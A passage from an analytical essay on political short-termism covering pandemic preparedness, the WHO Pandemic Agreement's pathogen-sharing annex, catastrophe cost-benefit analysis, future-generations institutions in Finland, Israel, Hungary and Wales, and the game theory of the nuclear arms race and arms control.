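A better test would vary the delay and the strength of the guarantee independently. Some people would read that the benefit comes in five years and others in 40, and half of each group would also read that the law reserves the money for that purpose. If distrust causes the gap in support between the two delays, the guarantee should close most of it, but if impatience does, the gap should remain even among people who fully believe the guarantee. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional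 Context*, took a step toward this test by studying how support depends on the institutions that carry out a policy. Their follow-up studies found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the money went into a dedicated trust fund, and higher fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government oversaw the project instead of Congress. This shows that credibility matters, but a guarantee could raise support at every delay without eliminating impatience.

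Distrust of long-term promises does not fully explain the disaster data. Voters did not reward flood projects that a president started and finished in one term, even though politicians had little time to break their promise. It seems more likely that voters did not see the benefit or preferred personal payments. The remedy depends on the cause: impatient voters would need compensation or a push, distrustful voters would need a credible commitment, and voters who never notice prevention would need to see it.

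### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

Much pandemic preparation is domestic, even though pandemics cross borders. A country that stocks protective equipment and expands its laboratories mainly protects its own people. According to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026), Brazil entered the COVID-19 pandemic short of test materials and laboratory capacity, which made chains of infection hard to trace. Brazil could have avoided that shortage without the cooperation of foreign governments. Separately, its response suffered because its president denied the science.

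The United States has an unusually strong reason to pay for prevention. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite an October 2020 estimate that COVID-19 would cost the country $16 trillion, based on a forecast of 625,000 American deaths. The confirmed toll has since passed 1.2 million. If a pandemic that bad strikes about once a century, the risk is 1 per cent a year, and cutting it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year to the United States alone.

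In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, including protective equipment and prototype vaccines against the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic. A proposed network to monitor American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run. If the building cost is spread over a decade, the two programs would cost about $30 billion a year. That is close to the $32 billion benefit of cutting the risk by a fifth, so the case would be thin if they achieved only that, but the benefit estimate leaves out worse pandemics and all benefits to other countries. If the estimate is roughly right, the United States would gain by paying for the programs even if no other country contributed. Short-termism would then explain a failure to pay better than free-riding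 would. However, the $88.2 billion was only a request, and the experience of Katrina would lead us to expect such a request soon after a disaster. A harder test is whether funding continues after voters lose interest.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Other parts of preparedness do need cooperation. A vaccine maker in Europe needs samples and genetic sequences from wherever a new virus appears, and the country where it appears needs vaccines it may be unable to make. The World Health Organization (WHO) tried to set terms for this exchange in the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that its member states adopted on 20 May 2025. The member states left the hardest part to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

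The agreement already outlines the bargain. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as it comes off the line. They would donate at least half of that, or 10 per cent of production, and sell the rest at affordable prices. The annex has to specify which companies count as participants, what they must sign and when.

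Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), written for a German political foundation, compares the two plans that came before them in July, the African countries' "federated" model and the European Union's "hybrid" model. Both include legally binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO. They differ over who holds the samples and data, on what conditions others may use them, and when the duty to share benefits begins. Under the African plan, according to *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* (UA.News), states or regions would keep control of the material. A manufacturer would need one contract with the country or regional hub for access and another with WHO for sharing benefits.

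Supporters of tighter terms point to COVID-19, when countries shared samples and sequences within days but people in poorer countries waited months or years for vaccines. The AIDS Healthcare Foundation's *Legal Experts Warn Proposed Pandemic Deal Undermines Equity* promotes a brief objecting that the hybrid model would give some users data with no conditions and others data on a promise to sign a contract later. The foundation is campaigning against the model, so its description is partisan, but the worry is reasonable. Sharing comes before vaccines, and a company that already has the sequence loses little by refusing to pay for it. That explains why almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round raised contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). But strict conditions could slow research in the first days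 of an outbreak, when speed matters most. Before that round, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that "ideological polarisation" over access could derail the whole agreement.

This is not quite a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal on African terms is worth 4 to African countries and 2 to European ones, a deal on European terms is worth 2 to African countries and 4 to European ones, and having no deal is worth 1 to each side. Both sides prefer either deal to none, but each may hold out in the hope that the other will give way. The temptation to cheat comes after they agree, when one side has handed over its samples and the other still owes the vaccines. Binding contracts would address the cheating, but one side would still have to concede on the terms.

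Short-termism makes it easier for governments to hold out for better terms. If a severe pandemic comes about once a century, a year's delay has only about a 1 per cent chance of mattering, and the officials responsible may have left by the time it does. Still, more patient governments might not settle any sooner, because the terms could bind them for decades and a government that cares about the future has more reason to insist on good ones. After the September talks, some delegations told Third World Network, an organisation that takes the developing countries' side, that the parties had no reason to rush given the stakes. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, disagreed in November: "The deadline is the next pandemic, which could arrive at any time."

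The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, and it has also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, WHO's existing rules on reporting outbreaks, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article from a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. This could be free-riding, since Americans would benefit from any outbreak data that other countries published openly. It could also be deadlock, if the American government prefers no agreement to being bound by one. The withdrawal alone is not enough to tell which. Either way, the agreement would not include a country with a large drug industry.

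In the autumn of 2026 the UN General Assembly called on negotiators to finish the annex. Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex.

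### What people alive today would pay for

Like the economist Charles Jones, Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of the calculation. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply a 17 per cent risk of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. On those estimates, an American's chance of dying in one in that decade is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

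They propose a package of measures against all three dangers, including the pandemic programmes above, work on AI safety and stronger nuclear inspections. To value the lives it would save, they use a figure that agencies derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The calculation for the United States runs as follows:

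| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a global catastrophe over ten years | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in each American's risk of death (at least 5/9 of that) | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average, out of 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
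| Part that goes to Americans already alive (80 per cent) | $517 billion |
| Cost of the package | under $400 billion |

Most of these inputs are cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and 7 per cent is a high discount rate. The benefits are more than twenty times the costs with the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3 per cent discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point fall in risk, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely.

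The first row is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley base the 0.1 points on a thought experiment rather than on evidence about what each measure would achieve. They judge that, in a large set of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. They admit that a full defence would need more space. For the benefits to Americans now alive to match the $400 billion cost, the package would have to cut the risk by about 0.08 points. That is around 4 per cent of the risk if Ord's estimate is right, which seems achievable. If the true risk is a tenth of his estimate, it is around 40 per cent, which is far more doubtful.

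Some of the measures could also be poor value even if the package as a whole is good value. The wastewater network accounts for more than a third of the itemised cost, and Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can be based on the observed frequency and cost of pandemics like COVID-19, without forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

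If the calculation holds even for part of the package, much of the neglect does not come from a conflict between present and future people. Still, a measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point fall in risk would not be worth it for the United States alone. It could be worth it for a group of countries that split the bill, which brings back the problem of free-riding. Other measures, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, offer people alive today very little. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund those only as far as present citizens are willing to pay out of concern for later generations.

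## Acting for later generations: an experiment and four institutions

Some precautions would help only people not yet born, and no agreement between today's governments can make those precautions worth the cost to today's taxpayers. In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), the American philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that this problem is separate from free-riding between countries, and harder to solve.

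Gardiner starts with a simplified case in which generations never overlap. Each generation can burn cheap fuel and leave the damage to its successors, or it can show restraint and give up some of the benefit. Almost every generation would rather all generations showed restraint than none. Yet when its turn comes, each does better by polluting, whatever the others do. Gardiner calls this the Pure Intergenerational Problem.

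Suppose restraint costs a generation 1 and gives the next generation a benefit of 2. The payoffs are then:

| | All generations show restraint | None does |
|---|---|---|
| **First generation** | −1 | 0 |
| **Each later generation** | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |

Two neighbours who can each give up 1 so that the other gains 2 are in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Both gain from a binding contract, so both have a reason to sign it. The first generation has no such reason, because it gives up 1 and receives nothing, since nobody before it showed restraint. It would turn the contract down even if a court could enforce it for centuries.

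If the first generation refuses, the second inherits the damage and, like the first, would have to restrain itself without having benefited from earlier restraint. Gardiner describes this as a domino effect. Any generation asked to begin can truthfully answer that it would be making sacrifices for other people's benefit.

Repetition doesn't help, because later people can neither reward the present generation nor retaliate against it. The other usual remedy, an institution that punishes defectors, doesn't help either. Gardiner thinks the obstacles to setting one up among contemporaries are largely practical, but that generations that never coexist have no way to coerce each other.

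Real generations overlap, and today's children will one day decide how well to treat today's adults. Gardiner accepts that this complicates the basic problem but doubts that it solves it. Overlap should help most with harm that arrives within a few decades. It protects much less against carbon dioxide, because about a quarter of it stays in the air more or less forever, according to an estimate he cites.

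A generation can also recover the cost of restraint by leaving its successors less of something else. If it spends 1 on cutting pollution and 1 less on roads for the future, it loses nothing, and the next generation still gains as long as those roads would have been worth less than 2 to them. But this works only if the present generation was already going to leave them something.

It therefore matters how selfish generations really are. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner considers three explanations for why each generation passes burdens on to later ones. People may care only about themselves, or they may have a shallow idea of what is good for them. He thinks the most important explanation is that people do care about their successors, but elections and markets give that concern almost no way to affect policy. He acknowledges that this is an empirical question.

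### Five players and a pool of 100 units

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues reported an experiment in which each "generation" of five players shared a pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20. If the five took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled to 100 for the next generation; if they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game would last five generations on average.

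In the threshold experiments described earlier, players who paid were protecting their own money. Players in this experiment gained nothing by taking less, because the benefits went to strangers recruited later. A selfish player would take 20. Hauser and colleagues called anyone who took 10 or less a cooperator.

Although 68 per cent of players cooperated when they chose individually, the pools still collapsed. Only four of the 18 games that continued to a second generation still had a pool. Two pools reached the third generation and none reached the fourth.

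In another 20 games, the players voted. Each proposed an amount, and all five received the median, the middle one of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. In the Harvard Gazette's *Tomorrow isn't such a long time*, Rand explained that if everyone received the average, a player who expected someone else to ask for 20 would have to ask for 0 to balance it. With the median, he said, people can ask for what they want.

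Hauser and colleagues give two reasons why voting succeeded. First, it lets a majority restrain a minority. Three players who propose 10 outvote two who propose 20, whereas a single player who takes 20 can ruin a pool when everyone chooses alone. Second, voting reassures people who will hold back only if others do, because everyone receives the same amount and nobody has to worry about being exploited. The share of cooperators rose from 68 to 88 per cent.

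To estimate roughly how much each reason contributes, suppose that every cooperator takes or proposes 10, every defector takes or proposes 20, and players decide independently.

| Rule | Share of cooperators | Chance that one generation saves the pool | Chance that 15 in a row do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 68% | 15% | almost nil |
| Binding vote, nobody reassured | 68% | 81% | 4% |
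| Binding vote | 88% | 99% | 81% |

For a single generation, most of the benefit comes from outvoting the defectors. Over 15 generations the reassurance matters more, because if one pool in five fails in each generation, almost all are soon gone. In a simulation by Hauser and colleagues that drew at random on their players' real decisions, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under binding votes, close to the 81 per cent in the table.

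They also tried a vote that bound only three of the five players. The other two took what they liked without knowing the result. If the three voters take 10 each, 20 units remain for the other two, and if one of them takes all 20, the pool survives only if the other takes nothing. The free players can therefore undo the vote, and voters who expect this have less reason to hold back. In the simulation, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations. This is the rate expected if each generation has about a three-in-four chance of saving the pool, so the vote would look fairly successful over only one or two generations.

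Full voting still worked fairly well when the researchers made cooperation less attractive. Lowering the limit from 50 units to 40 or 30 reduced the chance of saving the pool by about 15 percentage points for every ten units. Lowering the probability of a further generation from 80 per cent to 70 or 60 reduced the chance of saving the pool by about 5 points for every ten-point drop.

Voting solved a problem among the five players in one generation, but it could not have made them care about the next five, since a selfish majority would have voted to take everything. The result therefore supports Gardiner's third explanation, at least where the sums are small and the consequences are clear. Players in this game knew exactly what total would save the pool and voted on nothing else, while real voters, who failed to reward disaster preparedness, rarely get such a clear choice.

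After adjusting for income and several other differences, Hauser and colleagues also found that the more democratic of 128 countries had more sustainable energy policies. This is only a correlation, and democracies differ from other countries in many ways that are hard to measure. A national vote also binds only one country, so when the resource is global, foreign governments are like the two players who could take what they liked.

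### Finland, Israel and Hungary

Future generations cannot vote, but a parliament can appoint someone to represent them. Finland, Israel, Hungary and Wales have all done this, giving their appointees very different powers.

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It also studies new technologies and advises other committees. It seldom handles bills and cannot block them, so it is hard to name a law it changed. Its clearest effect is to make every government write down its long-term expectations and answer questions about them. The committee has lasted more than 30 years, and others have imitated it. Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner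 Calls for 'Committee for the Future'* describes a proposal for a Welsh version, based on similar bodies in Finland, Lithuania and elsewhere.

Israel gave its guardian far more power. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations and put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge. The commission could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills, and it could delay a bill while it prepared its opinion. It could not affect the decision about its own future. When Shoham's term ended in 2006 the Knesset appointed no successor, and it later repealed the law. Two academics told a Welsh parliamentary inquiry that the commission's considerable powers had ultimately led to its end, according to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026). (The Senedd is the Welsh parliament.)

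Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He could investigate complaints, obtain documents, comment on bills and ask authorities to halt environmental damage. From 2012 a new law made the post a less independent deputy's job under a single general ombudsman. The law merged other specialist ombudsmen too, so the demotion was not necessarily a reaction to Fülöp's work.

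The weaker office could still be useful. In 2018 Hungary's parliament passed a bill to let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The deputy for future generations had no binding power to stop the bill but argued against it. The president referred it to the Constitutional Court, which struck it down as a threat to groundwater. The court could do this because Hungary's constitution obliges the state to preserve natural resources, including water, for future generations.

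### The Welsh act after ten years

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 creates a guardian and also places duties on public bodies. Councils, health boards and the Welsh Government must meet present needs without compromising the ability of later generations to meet theirs. They must set objectives that serve seven national goals, and consider long-term needs and prevention when making decisions.

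A Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies and can formally review what they do. A body under review must take part and reply to the commissioner's recommendations, but it need not follow them. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that this is "not a strong power, but it is the strongest power that I have". Only his predecessor, Sophie Howe, has used it, and only twice. She said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action.

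The best-known test of the act was the Welsh Government's plan to build a relief road for the M4 motorway around Newport, across a protected wetland called the Gwent Levels, at a cost of £1.32 billion in 2015 prices. Howe objected that the plan did not fit the act. Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* that the government told the public inquiry her criticism was "wholly unwarranted". The inquiry's inspector recommended building the road, but in June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, refused to go ahead.

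The journalist Liz Fisher describes Howe's intervention as a major factor in that decision. According to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019), Drakeford cited cost and environmental damage, and said the damage would have been reason enough even if the road had been affordable. That is consistent with Howe having persuaded him, but he might well have refused without her, because he had been first minister for only about six months, money was short, and his government had just declared a climate emergency. Howe welcomed the decision, but two weeks later Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, reported that she and the government still disagreed fundamentally about what the act meant.

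The case also shows that it can be hard to tell what later generations need. The inspector thought the road would relieve an acute traffic problem and that, with the promised replacement land, the Levels would be larger and in better ecological condition in the medium term. Drakeford expected permanent harm. The act contained no rule for choosing between these predictions.

After ten years, verdicts on the act are mixed. The National Infrastructure Commission for Wales told the inquiry that the act had helped change the culture of public services. In one small success, a regenerative seaweed farm used the act to win an appeal against a short-term licence, according to Price in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*. But Walker said that Wales was not on track to achieve its seven goals, and the auditor general found that the act was not producing the system-wide change its supporters had intended.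 Several witnesses pointed out that it is hard to attribute any particular decision to the act.

Funding for prevention tests the act better than the motorway does, because the act is meant to protect such spending from short-term pressure. Walker asked the government to ring-fence funds for prevention and increase them over time. The government refused, saying that ring-fencing would limit public bodies' control of their budgets and that preventive spending is hard to separate from the rest. These are reasonable administrative objections, but the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) concludes that public bodies still fail to put long-term thinking ahead of short-term budget pressures.

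Walker has about £1.6 million a year to influence a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, and ministers control his office's budget. The office used to draw on financial reserves to pay for formal reviews, his strongest power. It can no longer keep reserves, so these reviews now depend partly on money from a government he may want to review.

The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned the inquiry about "future-generations washing", meaning using the language of the act while undermining it in practice. Gardiner similarly feared that weak climate treaties let each generation appear to take the future seriously while it goes on exploiting its position. Eight days after the committee's critical verdict appeared, the minister responsible, Jane Hutt (2026), wrote that the act underpins everything the Welsh Government does.

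The committee's evidence was split fairly evenly between supporters of persuasion and supporters of enforcement, and it settled on a compromise. It recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court when their decisions contradict the act, and that the Senedd, instead of ministers, appoint and fund the commissioner. It wanted draft findings from a government review by June 2027 and any changes in place before the 2030 election. Since the May 2026 election, this has been a task for a new government. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), that government must also set its own objectives under the act and publish a report on future trends within a year of the election.

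### A declaration at the United Nations

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations along with the wider Pact for the Future. Member states promised to take later generations into account in their decisions and to make more use of forecasting and long-term planning. The declaration is not legally binding and creates no court or inspectorate, so a government that ignores it risks only some damage to its reputation.

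The declaration took note of the secretary-general's plan to appoint a special envoy for future generations. Price, marking ten years of the Welsh commissioner in 2026, still described the envoy as a UN proposal. The General Assembly is due to review progress at a high-level meeting in the session that begins in September 2028.

Gardiner wants something much stronger, a global constitutional convention devoted to future generations. But the delegates would represent governments now in power, which would also have to ratify the result. The first generation in his own model would refuse to ratify it. A convention has a chance only if today's citizens care enough about later generations to accept a deal that requires some sacrifice.

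### Stronger guardians and the case against them

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and MacAskill argue that political short-termism has several causes, so no single reform will fix it. Officials may lack good information about the future. They may also be impatient, or care mainly about people they know. Even well-informed, patient politicians face elections, short budget periods and the risk that a successor will cancel what they started.

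John and MacAskill propose four reforms. Research institutes inside government, with control over their own agendas, would report publicly on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. Bills with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years would need a "posterity impact statement", much as many large building projects need an environmental one. A permanent "futures assembly" of between 50 and 250 randomly chosen citizens would advise the government on behalf of later generations. They suggest paying the members as much as national legislators and replacing them after about two years, which gives members enough time to learn the job but leaves interest groups little time to win them over. They propose the fourth reform, a legislative house for future generations, much more tentatively.

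The assembly is the most interesting of the four because it tries to answer the objection about legitimacy in advance. Its members would not be elected, but they would resemble the population and have no campaigns to finance or seats to defend. John and MacAskill expect the assembly's advice to carry almost as much authority as a public consensus. Their main example is Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016, whose work led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

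That is good evidence that randomly chosen citizens can handle a divisive issue. It is weaker evidence that the public would accept a sacrifice for people who don't exist yet, because abortion law affects people alive today and Irish voters had the final say.

The legitimacy objection is stronger against a guardian who can delay or block laws. Voters can remove a politician who misjudges what they want, but future people cannot correct or dismiss their guardian. The guardian has to guess what they would want, and the M4 dispute shows how far two careful officials can differ on that. A guardian could also present an ordinary political preference as the interest of future people. If voters came to believe this was happening, they might trust the government less, and distrust is one reason people are unwilling to pay for long-term policies.

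John and MacAskill could reply that present arrangements have a legitimacy problem too, because they impose serious risks on people who have no say. That seems right, and it is a reason to give future people some protection, but it doesn't settle who should provide that protection or how much power they should have.

Another objection is that politicians abolish guardians that become a nuisance. Israel's commission is the standard example, and Finland's weak but durable committee seems to confirm the pattern. However, four cases are too few to establish it, and one of John and MacAskill's own examples counts against it. The US Office of Technology Assessment could only advise Congress. It produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995, and 91 per cent of congressional staff in a 1990 study rated its reports as useful or better. Congress still closed it, so limited powers may make a guardian less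 of a nuisance without protecting it from abolition.

We also don't know how much any of these reforms would achieve. *Longtermist institutional reform report*, written for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, is sympathetic to giving future people political representation. But it says it is uncertain what drives short-termism and how much policy would change if reforms removed the causes. None of the four institutions gives a clear answer, partly because none was set up so that researchers could compare its decisions with what would have happened otherwise.

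The Hungarian well case and the Welsh committee's recommendation both suggest a middle course, in which a guardian with no veto brings a case and a court applies a duty that elected politicians wrote. Parliament can still change that duty, but it has to do so openly. Another option is to put long-term questions directly to voters. When Californians approved the flood-control bonds after Hurricane Katrina, the result bound every taxpayer, including those who voted against it, much as the median vote bound Hauser's players. The comparison is imperfect, because many who voted for the bonds probably expected to benefit from the levees themselves.

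## The nuclear arms race and arms control

Game theorists have usually looked to the relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union to explain why the two countries built tens of thousands of warheads, and have modelled the arms race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Indifference to later generations can't explain the buildup, because a nuclear war would kill people who are alive today, quite possibly including the leaders who started it.

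### Building weapons and using them

Suppose a nuclear arsenal costs 1 unit to build, and a country with an arsenal can take territory or concessions worth 2 units from a rival without one. If both countries have arsenals, neither can take anything.

| Building weapons | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. A therefore builds regardless of what B does, and B, facing the same payoffs, also builds. Each ends up with −1 in a standoff that would have left them both at 0 if neither had built. The payoffs follow the order of a prisoner's dilemma, 1 > 0 > −1 > −2.

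Using the weapons is a different decision. Suppose each side has enough of them to strike back after an attack, but a first strike destroys some of the victim's missiles. The attacker loses 6 in the retaliation and the victim loses 10. If both strike at once, each loses 8.

| Using weapons | B holds fire | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 0, 0 | −10, −6 |
| **A strikes** | −6, −10 | −8, −8 |

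Now A wants to hold fire if B will, and to strike only if B is about to. This is a stag hunt, and with these numbers A should hold fire if it thinks B is more than 25 per cent likely to do the same.

That margin depends on how well the missiles can survive an attack. If a first strike destroyed most of them, so that the attacker lost only 1 and each side lost 5 in a simultaneous exchange, A would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that B would not strike. A false alarm would be far more dangerous, although neither side had become any more aggressive. A country can therefore benefit if its enemy's missiles are hard to destroy. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recalled that some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles. Missile defence can have the opposite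 effect. A shield that stops part of the retaliation reduces the damage its owner would suffer after striking first, so it can frighten a rival even if the owner wants only protection.

### Races that begin with fear

Jervis's article is best known for its account of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Some defences, such as bars on a house's windows, threaten nobody. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, and any navy large enough to do that could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. The British saw the German fleet as a weapon aimed at them and often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

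The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and defensive weapons look like offensive ones. Long-range nuclear missiles fit the second condition well, because a missile looks the same whether its owner plans to retaliate or to strike first. Two governments that want only to keep what they have may then arm against each other out of fear alone. Each knows its own intentions are peaceful, and if it assumes the other knows this too, it will read the other's arming as proof of aggression.

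Planners can also make a race look unavoidable by leaving out an option. Jervis found a British army memorandum from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but he preferred that to letting Russia build alone, so he favoured building. He never mentioned the option of neither country building.

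However, some rivals are aggressive. Jervis pointed out that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances they could satisfy, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. To choose between reassurance and resistance, a government has to know what the other side prefers.

### What the two sides wanted

For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed the US Senate and people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed public declarations from both countries. He concluded that the two sides were probably in a "perceptual dilemma", in which each liked mutual disarmament best and disarming alone least, but believed that the other would most like to be the only one with weapons.

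In a perceptual dilemma, both sides have the preferences of a stag hunt, but each believes the other has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects its rival to arm whatever happens, so it arms too, which the rival takes as confirmation. The resulting arms race looks like a real prisoner's dilemma from outside, but correcting these mistaken beliefs would be enough to end it.

*The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) added a survey in which members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments estimated what American and Soviet leaders preferred. They had less reason than senators to flatter either government, though they could only guess. Plous had also narrowed his claim by then. He accepted that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that the perceptual dilemma described the race better by the time he was writing.

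Surveys are weak evidence on this question, since few politicians would tell a researcher that they prefer nuclear superiority to peace, and secret documents are better. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) used declassified American papers to study talks that had come close to a disarmament treaty by May 1955 and then failed. He found that the United States did not want an agreement at the time, and concluded that the game was deadlock. Deadlock requires both sides to prefer the race, but one unwilling side is enough to prevent a treaty. Evangelista also stressed the coalitions inside each government, which a matrix omits if it treats the United States as a single player.

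Plous's best evidence is an experiment on the remedy, reported in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987). People played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. Keeping to the status quo led to continued competition in both games, while a series of disarmament initiatives drew significantly more cooperation from players in the perceptual dilemma. The theory predicts this result, because the best reply to a rival's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is to exploit it. A government that is unsure which game it is in could therefore learn something by taking a small, reversible first step toward disarmament.

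### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to stop the race came when only the United States had the bomb. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. It would have given an international authority a worldwide monopoly on most major areas of atomic energy, including the materials and plants needed to make a bomb. The idea came from a committee guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and Baruch added penalties for violators. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he wanted punishment to be "immediate and certain", with no veto in the UN Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, each following a further step in international control.

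Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss enforcement. He also refused to give up the veto, which was the Soviet Union's main protection in an organisation where most members sided with the United States.

Each plan left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have accepted international control while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. The two countries also could not return in 1946 to an equal starting point, the harmless 0, 0 in the first matrix, because American scientists would still know how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists had not yet built one.

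Better sequencing might not have rescued the plan. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, attributes the Soviet refusal to Stalin's progress towards his own bomb and his unwillingness to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If so, the Soviet side at least was close to deadlock.

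President Truman would not compromise either, and refused to eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own, according to a history by the Los Alamos National Laboratory. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but it failed within weeks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

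In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The two governments expected different things from an agreement, had conflicting interests around the world and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet side.

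### Treaties and how to check them

Later agreements required much less, and most of them limited things that a rival could observe. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries can detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests, which are easier to hide, because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

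In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept international inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries did not want a bomb or relied on an ally's. It also required little of the two superpowers, which both preferred a world with few other nuclear states.

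SALT I, signed in 1972, was the first agreement to limit the superpowers' own arsenals. It froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside them, so SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and the world's stockpile did not peak until 1986. A companion treaty helped preserve each side's ability to retaliate by restricting missile defences.

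Later treaties allowed inspections. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let each side inspect the other's bases to verify compliance. START I, signed in 1991, combined inspections with lower limits on long-range weapons.

The first matrix suggests why satellites were good enough to begin with. A country that cheats gains 1 in each round until its rival notices and loses 1 in each round after that. Using the condition from the opening section, a country that doesn't expect to get away with it for more than k years will comply if

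wᵏ ≥ (1 − 0) / (1 − (−1)) = 0.5,

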